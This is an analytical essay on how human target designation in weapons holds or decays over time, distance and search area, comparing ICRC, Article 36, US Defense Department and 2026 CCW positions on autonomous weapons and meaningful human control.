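# Time, distance and area limits on human target designation in weapons

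## What a person fixes when designating a target

In military usage, designating a target means marking a particular object, point or area for attack. The strike follows after a delay of perhaps a second for a tank gunner, many minutes for a cruise missile, or hours for a munition that circles until it finds a target. Because things move during that delay, a person who marked one vehicle may hit another, or an empty stretch of road, without anyone having chosen that outcome.

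Gunners have always had this problem, but it became a legal and diplomatic one too once weapons could do more of the work of finding targets. An autonomous weapon is one that, after a person activates it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) point out that the people who configure and use such a weapon will not necessarily know exactly what it will strike, or where, when and in what circumstances. They ask how long before a strike, and how far from it, a person may make the judgements required by international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. IHL obliges attackers to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive, and to take precautions. States discuss autonomous weapons under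 the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty.

Many participants in that discussion want "meaningful human control" over weapons, meaning roughly that people should know enough about an attack, and have enough influence over it, for it to be really their doing. The British organisation Article 36 coined the phrase. According to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, Article 36 meant control over *individual attacks*, though people soon began using the phrase without those words. The omitted words matter here because it is hard to control an individual attack without knowing which object it will hit.

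### One truck, from first sighting to impact

Suppose a drone crew is watching video of a single military truck on a country road, among civilian cars and lorries. The truck is carrying ammunition, so nobody disputes that it is a lawful target when the crew first sees it. Some of the lorries are about the same size. Further on, the road runs under trees and then through a village with a fuel station, where vehicles stop and leave in a different order.

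For targets that appear at short notice, NATO doctrine has a standard sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, then exploit and assess the result. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes both this sequence and the slower process for planned attacks, in which staff build a file on each candidate target, review it and put the target on a series of lists. At the end of the planned process, the people carrying out the attack must still make a "positive identification" by confirming, by eye or electronic means, that what is in front of them is the target the staff approved.

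The attack on the truck begins with *observation*. The crew may make the terrible mistake of choosing a civilian lorry they believe is military, but the object struck would still be the one they chose. The object struck can first differ from the object chosen because of the next step, *designation*, when the crew has to turn "that truck there" into something a weapon can use, such as coordinates, an image, or a description with a boundary around it. Each of these captures less than the crew had in mind. Coordinates, for instance, have a target location error, the distance between where people believe the target is and where it is.

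*Launch* may follow at once, or only after someone has approved the strike and an aircraft is in position. If the crew looks again just before launch, it can update the target information to reflect any changes. During the *flight*, the truck may drive on, stop, or turn off the road. Unless someone sends the weapon updates, its information about the truck dates from launch or earlier.

Many weapons use their own sensor only towards the end of their approach. At *sensor activation*, the weapon starts scanning its search area, the ground or sea where the sensor may find and accept a target (military texts call this the "acquisition basket"). It may compare what it detects with a target profile, a general description such as a shape or a heat or radar signature. Once the sensor follows one object and the weapon steers towards it, the weapon has a lock. The weapon can lock onto a civilian lorry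 instead of the truck without the crew noticing, particularly if the crew has no picture from the weapon.

Then comes *impact*. Even a weapon that has followed the right truck all the way may reach it at a fuel pump beside a bus. The object is the one the crew chose, in surroundings that the crew never judged. (Whether the strike is still lawful at that point is a separate matter.)

### A point, an object or an area

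What can go wrong depends on which kind of thing the crew handed over.

A person can designate a target by giving the weapon a point on a map. The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a guidance kit for bombs, steers to coordinates, as do cruise missiles with pre-set destinations. Sari notes that these weapons cannot select a target. They work well against a bridge but poorly against a moving truck, because if the truck has driven on, the bomb hits the empty road or whichever car is now there. Parked vehicles pose a similar risk, since a truck may leave its parking space and a van may take its place at the same coordinates.

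The crew can instead designate an object, which a sensor then tracks. With a laser-guided bomb, a person or aircraft keeps a laser spot on the truck and the bomb follows the spot. Other weapons carry a seeker that locks on to the object before or after launch, and anti-radiation missiles home on the emissions of one radar. The target's movement then matters much less, because the weapon follows it. But the weapon can end up following the wrong object, for example if the truck goes under trees next to a lorry of the same size and the seeker tracks the lorry when both come out.

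Some weapons lock on to a target only after launch. According to a 2025 United States paper submitted to the CCW discussions and quoted by Sari, the operator generally fires such a weapon when they anticipate that it will find and lock on to the intended target. So for part of the flight, the operator relies on a prediction that the weapon will strike the target they chose. That prediction may be very good, and it nearly always will be when there is one ship on an otherwise empty sea.

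The crew can also give the weapon an area and a target description, and leave it to find its own target there. The Israeli Harpy does this with radars. An operator launches it into a defined area, where it circles, compares the radar emissions it picks up with a stored library of hostile signatures, and dives on a match. According to Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), the operator needs no prior intelligence on where any radar is, and the weapon breaks off if the radar stops emitting. The piece also describes the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided weapon that can match images from its seeker against target types learned beforehand. Matching images is harder than matching radar signals because the visible features are only a proxy for whatever makes the object a lawful target.

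An area designation fails when several objects meet the description, or when the only one that does is the wrong one. Suppose the crew draws a box around the road and specifies "military truck". If three such trucks are in the box, the weapon will attack one of them, which may not be the one the crew had been watching. If there are none, the closest match may be a farmer's lorry. As Sari remarks, knowing that mobile rocket launchers are legitimate targets does not settle whether a sensor has detected a launcher or an ice-cream van.

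IHL requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. Sari divides that duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and *individuating* it, which means confirming that the object classified is the one about to be struck. Sari argues that all four steps can be complete before launch when a person preselects the target. A weapon that selects its own target does the individuating itself, after launch.

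That seems right for a bridge but too simple for the truck. Sari's clearest case is a unique target at a known location, and a moving truck's location is known only at the moment someone looks. If the weapon then has to find the truck again among other vehicles, some of the individuating happens after launch, even though a person chose that specific truck.

The boundary between an object and an area is therefore not sharp, as Sari notes in a footnote. If operators widen the release parameters of a weapon that locks on after launch until its seeker may accept any member of a class within a search area, it gradually becomes a weapon that selects its own targets, even though its hardware is unchanged.

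### Delay, displacement, area and crowding

Three quantities govern how far the thing struck can drift from the thing chosen.

*Latency* is the time between the strike and the last observation of the target that a person relied on. It can be longer or shorter than flight time. If a missile flies for one minute toward a target chosen from a photograph that was an hour old at launch, the latency is sixty-one minutes. A slow drone has almost no latency if its operator watches the target until impact and steers by what the camera shows. Watching without being able to steer or abort does not reduce latency, because the operator can no longer act on the picture.

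*Displacement* is the distance between where the target was at that last observation and where it is when the weapon arrives. It can range from zero to the target's top speed multiplied by the latency. An hour-old sighting of a truck with its wheels off may therefore be more useful than a minute-old sighting of a moving truck.

*Area* is the size of the region the weapon searches. A weapon that flies to coordinates has almost no search area. A weapon locked onto an object searches a small patch around it, and a weapon like the Harpy searches the whole zone that the operator drew.

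How much these quantities matter depends on a fourth, the number of nearby objects that the weapon could strike instead of the target. Which objects count depends on the kind of designation. For a set of coordinates, they are anything that might be at that spot. For a lock, they are objects that resemble the target closely enough, and pass near enough, to draw the sensor away. For an area, they are everything inside it that fits the target profile. The scarcity of such objects probably explains much of the world's relaxed attitude to some highly automatic weapons. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles, has searched, tracked and fired without operator input since 1980, and more than twenty states besides the US have adopted it. Sari observes that such systems have so far worked mainly against objects that are military by nature, in places with few civilians.

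The quantities also affect one another. Greater latency gives a truck more time to move, so the weapon needs a larger search area to have a decent chance of finding it. The expected number of candidates is their density multiplied by that area, which grows with the square of the search radius in open country and more slowly on a road, where vehicles keep to a line. Delay alone can therefore leave a crew that chose one truck with a weapon that selects among several.

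### Weapons that strike a choice and weapons that choose

The rules that apply to a weapon depend on what a person fixes when designating a target. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 separates autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The CCW's expert group draws a similar line. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), covered systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening, even if a human had set the parameters of the target. An exclusion was added in March 2026, and by June the wording left out any system for which the people behind the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". According to the automatic transcript of the group's final session, United Nations (2026), France said that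 if a human does the targeting, the new text does not apply to the system and existing international law governs it.

Ireland objected that same day, calling the exclusion a loophole because it takes no account of time and space. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the afternoon, its delegate said that the longer and farther a system operates, the more the operator's assessment of the specific target degrades. Brazil had proposed tying the exclusion to the moment and circumstances of the attack. On the last day, the chair read out an understanding of what counts as a human choice, recorded in the United Nations transcript. It includes a particular formation that the personnel have identified, but not a category within which the system determines the objects. This distinction settles the clear cases, but the chair's explanation did not mention hours or kilometres, and the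 truck can go from fitting one description to fitting the other while the weapon is in the air.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report is not a treaty, and there may not be a treaty soon. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that the CCW's review conference in November ended without a mandate to negotiate one, after Russia blocked formal negotiations, and that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

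There are four views on what keeps a designation meaningful until the weapon strikes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants strict limits on how long an autonomous weapon may operate and over how large an area, so that a person can judge at activation everything it might strike. A second view is that time and area don't matter, and a designation lasts as long as the weapon follows the same object. A third view leaves commanders to set the limits case by case under existing law. Russia comes close to this view in the United Nations transcript of the September preparatory meeting, where its delegate wanted states to decide the forms and methods of control for themselves. The fourth view is that a designation stays meaningful only if a person can still withdraw it at any time before impact. This is a stronger demand than the one in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human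 control*, where the ICRC legal adviser Emily Defina lists supervision with the ability to intervene as one control among several.

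## The view that control requires limits on duration and area

People who want to limit how long and how widely an autonomous weapon operates usually base their case on meaningful human control. *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016), by Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, explains what the organisation means by the phrase. It starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding what is going on, does not really have control either. Human control therefore has to be substantial. Moyes prefers "meaningful" to "sufficient" or "appropriate", but thinks that states would still have to decide how much control is needed, and of what kind, whichever word they used.

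Roff and Moyes set out some of what human control requires in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016). The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user needs accurate information about the intended result, the weapon and the surroundings in which it will work. Someone has to act while that information is still relevant, and there has to be a way to intervene in time. Identifiable people must be accountable for what happens. Time and area mainly affect the user's information about the surroundings, because even someone who understands a weapon perfectly can't predict what it will hit in a place they know nothing about.

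### From foresight to limits

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Whoever launches an attack must be able to foresee its effects well enough to judge whether it is lawful.
2. A weapon that finds its own targets reacts to whatever it meets, so foreseeing its effects requires knowing what is in the place where it will search.
3. That knowledge goes out of date as time passes, and there is less of it per square kilometre as the area grows.
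4. So a weapon that stays active for too long, or over too wide an area, will strike in circumstances that nobody has judged.

The demand for foresight comes from IHL, which addresses its rules on precautions to people, "those who plan or decide upon an attack". According to Moyes, a machine never applies the law; it runs a process whose results a commander has anticipated, and if the commander could not anticipate them, nobody has applied the law. The ICRC agrees in its position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: Selected issues* (2025), which calls the use of a weapon with unforeseeable effects "tantamount to blind firing".

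Surroundings matter because they help determine how predictable a weapon's effects are. Article 36's 2019 paper *Target profiles* describes a hypothetical weapon that attacks anything with the heat of a vehicle engine. A commander who uses it against an armoured column in an empty desert can predict the result quite well. On a road with military and civilian traffic, the same weapon will destroy civilian cars even when it works as designed.

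Article 36 gives two reasons why the commander's knowledge decays. People and objects enter or leave the area in ways the commander could not anticipate, and the commander's intentions may change after launch. For example, the crew may want the ammunition truck destroyed at noon, but by two o'clock want the road kept open for its own side.

Landmines are probably the best historical evidence that duration matters. A mine covers almost no ground, so it would be among the easiest weapons to control if area were the only concern, but it can wait for months before something sets it off. Armies tried to compensate with fences, warning signs and patrols, but the fences decayed or the soldiers guarding the mines had to flee. Most states eventually decided that such measures were not enough, and in 1997 they agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. The mines' sensitivity was also a reason for the ban,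 since a typical anti-personnel mine goes off under anything heavier than about 10 kilograms, including children and goats. Anti-vehicle mines, which take about 150 kilograms to set off, can wait just as long and have not been banned.

The argument is weak where it concludes that a duration is "too long" or an area "too wide". Moyes claims that, where environments are equally complex, "greater area and greater time of operation necessarily mean reduced control". That is hard to dispute, but it shows only that control declines. Setting a limit also requires a judgment about how much control is enough.

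### One judgement for each attack

Another argument for the limits doesn't depend on the accuracy of forecasts. IHL requires people to make certain judgements about each *attack*. If a weapon could roam over a province for a week and strike whatever matched its target profile, its users might call the whole week one attack and make one judgement about it. Moyes and Roff fear that autonomy will widen the idea of an attack in this way, from a single tactical action to an operation or even a campaign. A commander could then approve a big operation as lawful on balance even though it included many strikes that would be illegal if judged separately.

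Their remedy is that a machine must not proceed from one attack to the next without a fresh human judgement. This would apply even to a weapon with superb sensors, so it is a useful argument against people who expect technology to solve the problem. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found experts divided on this point. Some held that more sophisticated weapons will need less control from their users during an attack, while others held that the law demands human judgement in context, however sophisticated the weapon is.

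This argument gives a reason to limit the duration and area of an attack, but nobody has settled where those limits should be. Roff and Moyes accept that one attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, and they call the permissible distance between those objects and the duration of the whole attack "open questions to some extent".

### Every possible strike

The ICRC has the most demanding version of the view. According to its 2025 position paper, users must assess, at the moment they activate an autonomous weapon, the lawfulness of all the strikes it could possibly make. They have to do this for the entire area and the whole period of activity, "whoever or whatever may trigger such strikes", and allow for any relevant change that they could reasonably foresee. (The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation, which not everyone accepts.)

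The word "all" matters because it isn't enough for a commander to expect that the weapon will most likely hit a troop carrier. If the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to set the weapon off too, the ICRC considers activating it an indiscriminate attack. The ICRC takes the same view if the commander doesn't know what else might set the weapon off.

The same demand applies to proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm. The user has to weigh the harm and the military advantage of each strike without knowing where or when it will happen. If several loitering weapons attack the radars of one air-defence system as part of a larger operation, the ICRC allows the user to count what each strike contributes to the operation as a whole, but unrelated strikes need separate justification.

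Nobody could meet a literal requirement to foresee every possible strike, because a freak event could always produce a bad one. The phrase about reasonable foresight makes the rule usable, but it also brings back the question of how much a user must foresee, which "all" seemed to settle. The requirement still explains why the ICRC wants *strict* limits. Every additional hour or square kilometre adds situations that a user must think through, and the ICRC argues that users can only do this if they keep the number of situations small.

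In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), published in June ahead of the CCW's review conference, the ICRC asked states to negotiate limits on the duration, geographic scope and scale of use of autonomous weapons, and on the types of targets and situations of use. These limits would apply to autonomous weapons not covered by two proposed prohibitions, one on unpredictable weapons and one on weapons that target people directly. The ICRC did not specify a number of hours or square kilometres.

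### Minutes against hours

Two weapons built to destroy air-defence sites differ greatly in how long they can operate after launch. HARM is an American missile that homes on radar emissions, while the Harpy circles over an area until it detects a hostile radar. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, which draws on Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, puts HARM's time between launch and detonation at about four and a half minutes and its range at about 55 miles (89 kilometres). The Harpy can search for two and a half hours, some 33 times as long. CEPA, a Washington think tank, gives the Harpy up to nine hours, or 120 times as long. The two Harpy figures may describe different versions of the weapon.

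Suppose a crew fires a HARM at a radar whose position it knows. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers less than four kilometres during the missile's flight, so the crew needs to know about traffic only within four kilometres of the radar to work out which cars could be beside it at impact. That may be feasible. If the crew instead sends a Harpy drone to search a circle with a radius of ten kilometres for two and a half hours, the car can cover 125 kilometres in that time. A car that ends up in the circle may have started anywhere within about 57,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Croatia. The crew cannot survey traffic over such a large area before launch, so it has to rely on general expectations, such as that armies keep their radars away from busy places.

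This overstates the danger somewhat, because most cars in a region are not heading for the radar and the Harpy ignores cars. Civilians are at risk mostly because they may be near the radar when the Harpy strikes. But the HARM crew can at least consider who is near one particular radar, while the Harpy crew must consider who might be near any hostile radar that switches on in the circle that afternoon.

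The comparison also changes two things at once, because in the example HARM has less time and a person has picked out one emitter for it. A Harpy confined to a few hundred metres around one known, fixed radar would be much more predictable than the usual Harpy, even late in its flight. So time doesn't account for the whole difference.

Article 36 would count only the space and time in which the weapon's sensors can trigger a strike, not the whole journey. A loitering weapon that flies for an hour with its targeting switched off and then searches for ten minutes would have a duration of ten minutes. But the crew's information still ages during the hour in the air, so Article 36 also proposes a separate duty to keep the search close enough in time to the human judgement for that judgement to be relevant.

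### The other limits

None of these authors thinks that limits on time and area would be enough. The simplest reason is that a weapon can hit the wrong target immediately. Suppose the ammunition truck is on the road with nine civilian lorries, and all ten vehicles fit the target profile equally well. A weapon that fires once has a one in ten chance of hitting the truck. Cutting the search from an hour to thirty seconds does not change those odds if all ten are there from the start.

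The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because their status is stable. A civilian truck becomes a lawful target while soldiers use it and stops being one afterwards, but it looks the same throughout. The ICRC warns that a weapon meant to attack utility trucks taken over by soldiers could easily attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

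The ICRC would also confine these weapons to situations without civilians or civilian objects, and cap the number of strikes each weapon can make. It wants a person to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off, as far as feasible. Where that isn't feasible, it wants a mechanism that destroys or neutralises the weapon. The ICRC presents much of this as existing practice. Most autonomous weapons now in use operate where civilians are absent or where armies keep civilians out, many are fixed in place, and almost all have a human supervisor. That suggests that armies could accept the restrictions, or at least could have until recently, because the ICRC worries that armies are moving towards a wider range of targets and situations.

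Boulanin, Davison and colleagues sort such measures into three groups. Some restrict the weapon, for example its targets, its operating time or the area it may search. Others control the environment, for example with barriers and exclusion zones. The rest concern how people interact with the machine, mostly by supervising it. At a workshop held by SIPRI and the ICRC in Stockholm in June 2019, participants worked through fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air. The scenarios differed in factors such as the presence of civilians, the target profile and the weapon's ability to loiter. No single combination of measures suited every case. For mobile weapons, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues call limits on time and space critically important, but add that they might not be sufficient alone.

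The measures can partly substitute for one another. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) suggests that a weapon with a broad target profile may need tighter limits on area and duration than one with a narrow profile. Supervision might similarly justify a longer flight. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) notes that many current loitering munitions reportedly require an operator to approve each strike, because civilians are so common on land and the time and place of a strike are so uncertain. If the operator examines the target properly before approving the strike, the hours already spent in the air hardly matter, because the latency is then measured from that examination.

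Supervision also has weaknesses, however, and some of them are reasons to keep the limits on time and area. People are bad at monitoring machines and get worse as the hours pass, so supervision becomes less reliable during the long operations it was supposed to make acceptable. An enemy can also jam the link between operator and weapon. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues conclude that users who expect jamming have to rely more on other measures, such as restrictions on targets and fail-safe mechanisms. Jamming also seems to be one of the better arguments for building in limits on time and area, because a timer and a boundary can still constrain a weapon after its operator has lost contact with it, provided that the timer works and the weapon can determine its position.

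### What a limit without a number rules out

A critic could say that "strict limits" sounds firm but commits nobody to anything. Article 36 has considered figures for the number and scale of strikes within an attack, and found such metrics "perhaps inevitably arbitrary". Its proposals on time and area contain no figures either, and would oblige users to set both so that a commander can fulfil their legal obligations. In 2017 it proposed that weapon reviewers ask whether area and time are or can be "sufficiently constrained", but admitted that its questions give no clear line between sufficient and insufficient control. Roff and Moyes say that "timely" intervention could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that setting the boundaries is a political choice.

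A more awkward problem is that time and area can be poor guides to predictability, because the chance of meeting something unforeseen also depends on how often such things appear. Suppose objects that the user did not foresee, but that would trigger the weapon, appear at a rate of $r$ per square kilometre per hour. If the weapon searches an area $A$ for a time $T$, the expected number of these objects is $rAT$, and if they appear independently, the chance of meeting at least one is $1-e^{-rAT}$.

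The rates in this example are invented. If $r$ is 0.0001 over open sea, a weapon that searches 500 square kilometres for two hours has about a 10% chance of meeting something unforeseen. If $r$ is 20 in a market town, a weapon that searches half a square kilometre for six minutes has a 63% chance, although its area multiplied by time is 20,000 times smaller. The town search could last only 36 seconds before its chance exceeded the one at sea. In reality, people often arrive in groups, as when a school lets out or a column of refugees passes. For the same average rate, grouping makes an encounter less likely than the formula suggests, but puts many more people in danger when one happens.

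Article 36 anticipated this objection in its 2016 paper. It conceded that a user may understand a large area of sea better than a smaller area of land, and it compared only environments of equal complexity. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues likewise say that the duration and area permissible under IHL depend on the weapon and the location, among other things. In the formula's terms, they want to limit $rAT$ rather than $A$ or $T$ alone. This answers the objection about the sea but strengthens the critic's point. If the limits vary with context, and the commander assesses the context, a confident commander can choose any duration.

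Even so, the view excludes a weapon that can search indefinitely with nobody able to stop it, and a string of attacks on unrelated targets under one approval. It also excludes searching a place about which the user knows too little to estimate $r$, such as a valley that a commander merely hopes is empty, because no duration is then short enough to be safe.

The ICRC's version excludes far more, because it allows users to activate these weapons only where there are no civilians. The market town is therefore off limits whether the search lasts six minutes or 36 seconds. Under that rule, limits on time and area have a fairly definite purpose, which is to end the search before the user loses grounds for believing that civilians are absent. Those grounds might last for hours at sea, or for as long as the roadblocks hold on a road that the army has just closed. Setting the limits is still a judgement,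 but another officer could ask what it is based on. Civilians are then protected mostly by being absent, and the timer and the boundary mainly ensure that the assumption of their absence stays true during the search.

If the ICRC's proposals became law, the crew targeting the ammunition truck could not lawfully release a weapon to search an area around a road full of farm lorries. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks on to a target that someone has already chosen. Its limits on duration and area would therefore not apply to a missile that the crew locked on to the truck before launch, even if the missile followed the truck into the village.

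## The view that a designation lasts while the weapon follows the same object

Some people think a choice of target lasts until impact as long as the weapon follows the same object. On this view, if the crew marks an ammunition truck and the missile hits that truck, the crew chose it, whether the flight took a minute or an hour. If the missile hits a farmer's lorry instead, nobody chose the lorry, even if the flight took two seconds.

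Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, makes a comparison that fits this view. He says a homing munition acts like "an attack dog sent by police to run down a suspect" (quoted in Lipton, 2023). The police choose the suspect, and the dog only works out how to get there. Scharre calls this "limited autonomy".

Holders of this view can agree that long flights are risky, because a missile has more chances to lose the truck in an hour than in a minute. But they think time matters only because it makes the weapon more likely to mistake another object for the truck, so a weapon that never made this mistake would not need a timer.

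### The American definition

The main text for this view is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Under this directive, a weapon remains semi-autonomous if it "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The software may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target, but the operator must still decide which targets to engage.

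The word "intended" makes a weapon's category depend on what it is for, not on what it hits. If a semi-autonomous missile destroys the farmer's lorry, that is an "unintended engagement" in the directive's terms, and the missile remains semi-autonomous.

Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 original, writes in *NOTEWORTHY*, a set of notes on the directive, that the substance of this definition has not changed since then. The 2023 version added a definition of "specific target group", which Scharre considers its most significant clarification. Under that definition, a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if the operator selects a particular formation of enemy tanks and lets the missiles divide them up, but not if the operator selects any tank of a particular model.

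The category determines how much scrutiny a weapon gets. Three senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review if they have no mode meant to work autonomously. They must still go through testing and finish an engagement within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and Horowitz (2025) complains that officials often cite an American requirement for a human in the loop that doesn't exist.

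These definitions may be about to change. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), a presidential memorandum ordered an updated directive. Gallego (2026), a US senator, dates the order to 5 June and worries that a hasty revision could cut testing or limit human judgement. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), gives a 90-day deadline, which would have been early September. No new text seems to have come out by early December.

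### A search area that probably holds the right target

Some missiles leave the aircraft before their own sensor can detect the target. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) describe this in air combat beyond visual range in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The pilot can't see the enemy aircraft and picks it using radar data, the aircraft's height and speed, and signals that help tell friend from foe. If the missile locks on only after launch, it carries no data about that particular aircraft. It flies to a point in space, switches on its seeker and looks for anything that meets its parameters.

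When its seeker activates, the missile has a search area and a target profile, much like a Harpy. The directive still classes it as semi-autonomous if its users rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the only targets then in the search area are ones the operator selected.

Under the rest of the definition, an operator either selected a target or did not. This clause makes the classification depend on probability instead, so a change in procedures alone can move a missile from one category to the other. The clause sets no minimum probability, and how far anyone can raise the probability depends on the circumstances.

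Suppose the crew fires a missile of this kind at the truck, and its seeker will search 500 metres of road and accept any lorry of about the right size. If such lorries are scattered at random, with one every two kilometres on average, there is a 78% chance that no other lorry is in the search area. With four per kilometre, the chance falls to about 14%. The crew could raise it to 67% by cutting the search to 100 metres. But a truck doing 50 kilometres an hour covers 100 metres in about seven seconds, so a small timing error could leave the truck outside the search area and a single civilian lorry inside it. The procedures therefore have to ensure that the truck's position is predicted accurately as well as that other vehicles are kept out of the search area, and the prediction gets worse with latency.

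The clause does not specify whether 67% is enough. Elsewhere in the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive also makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The Pentagon may therefore have figures for particular missiles, but there is no figure for the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

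The word "targets" is also ambiguous. A civilian lorry isn't a target in the ordinary sense, so a literal reader could ignore it when checking what is in the search area. The clause protects the lorry only if "targets" means anything the seeker would accept.

### Why homing might not be selecting

Scharre and Horowitz defend the American line partly with history. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Submarine crews fired it at ships they had already found, and the homing corrected their aim.

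Scharre and Horowitz argue that the same is true of modern homing missiles, which have so little time and room to manoeuvre that they are useless unless someone launches them at a specific target. If nothing is in view when the seeker switches on, the missile will probably run out of fuel. A crew can launch a loitering munition without a particular target in mind, even though its sensor and software may be no more sophisticated than a homing missile's.

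This is decent evidence about how crews have used homing weapons. But the uselessness argument works best where targets are scarce. Someone who fired a lorry-seeking missile down a busy road without choosing a particular lorry would probably still hit one. The defence also still depends on limits on time and area. The pilot can be confident that a missile will lock on to the chosen aircraft because the seeker searches briefly and has a narrow view. For missiles that lock on after launch, a short search of a small area is the main reason to believe that the designation has held.

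Scharre and Horowitz also argue that if a seeker were enough to make a weapon "select" its targets, autonomous weapons would have existed for nearly three-quarters of a century and the debate would be "a lot of fuss for nothing". They similarly object that the minimum standards of human control proposed by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control would, if strictly applied, ban weapons going back to the catapult.

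Major militaries would probably reject a definition covering weapons they have used for decades, but this doesn't show that seekers never select targets. Perhaps some old weapons do select targets, and people have tolerated it because the weapons do so briefly and in places with few bystanders. Some writers draw the line elsewhere. Heller (2023) includes Russia's Lancet drones among weapons with a fully autonomous mode, while describing them as circling a set area and then engaging a "preselected target".

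### What triggers the strike

The ICRC uses a different definition to exclude weapons that lock on. Under its 2025 position paper, a weapon is autonomous if, after a person activates it, information from its sensors triggers the use of force on the basis of a generalised target profile. Autonomy in other functions, such as navigation or "locking on" to pre-defined targets, "does not of itself" make a weapon autonomous. If the crew locks a missile on to the truck before launch, that does not make the missile autonomous under the American definition either.

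The ICRC and Scharre and Horowitz disagree about how to classify sensor-fuzed weapons, which release small submunitions that scan the ground for vehicles and fire at them. Scharre and Horowitz class them with guided munitions because the flight is so short that the crew has to know at launch which group of tanks it is attacking. The ICRC looks instead at what triggers the strike, and lists them among the autonomous weapons already in use.

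A missile that locks on after launch is hard to classify under the ICRC's definition. The seeker finds its target by matching a general signature, which suggests that the missile is an autonomous weapon. But the pilot had one aircraft in mind, which suggests that the missile is locking on to a pre-defined target. The classification depends largely on whether "pre-defined" means that someone has chosen an individual object or only described a type.

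### Losing the truck under the 2026 text

The CCW experts' report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and so causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), which quotes this wording, calls it a mixed success because it leaves key questions unresolved. The ICRC (2026) was more positive about the July draft of the paragraph, calling it "workable and principled".

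Suppose a missile is following the truck, and its seeker loses the truck under trees and finds it again when it comes out. The characterisation joins its three verbs with "and", so the missile fits it only if it can identify, select and engage. The missile clearly identifies and engages. Someone who holds the identity view would deny that it selects, because the crew selected the truck before launch and the missile is only finding it again.

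But a seeker that can find the truck again must be able to match what it detects to what it lost, and it could do this with five trucks in view as well as with one. Since the text defines autonomous weapons by what they can do, a literal reader could conclude that the missile is one even when only one vehicle comes out of the trees. A missile that breaks off its attack whenever it loses its lock would not meet the definition. The American definition would probably classify both missiles as semi-autonomous, because their users intend them to hit only the truck.

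One reply to the literal reading is that marking the truck was an intervention by a person operating the system, and the wording doesn't specify how recent an intervention has to be. The other is the chair's understanding, read out on the last day, under which a particular formation counts as a human choice if personnel have identified it. Both replies are fairly convincing while the missile is still following the truck the crew marked, but they are weaker once several vehicles could be that truck and software has to determine which one it is.

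Following the same object is harder in a networked system. Sari points out that the sensor that identifies a target, the one that validates it and the weapon that strikes it may change with the circumstances. A second drone on the far side of the trees might spot a truck and send its position to the missile. The designation then lasts only if the software correctly matches the second drone's truck to the one the crew marked.

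### Unbroken, recovered and mistaken locks

The view is easiest to test on a missile that the crew locks on to the truck before launch and cannot recall.

If the seeker keeps the truck in view until impact, the crew's choice determines what the missile hits, even if the flight lasts ten minutes longer or the crew loses contact with the missile. Tan mentions that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after the data link to the operator failed.

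Suppose the seeker loses the truck under the trees for ten seconds and then locks on to it again. At 50 kilometres an hour, the truck travels about 140 metres in that time. The gap hardly matters if the truck is the only vehicle there. But suppose a civilian lorry of the same size was also under the trees, and the seeker cannot tell the two apart when they emerge. It locks on to one of them, which by chance is the designated truck.

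On the simplest version of the view, the designation lasted because the missile hit the object that the crew marked. That seems too lenient, because the crew's choice only narrowed the possibilities to two vehicles, and the missile hit the marked one by luck. Holders of the view should probably also require that the missile hit the truck *because* it was the one the crew marked, through a process that would usually have found it.

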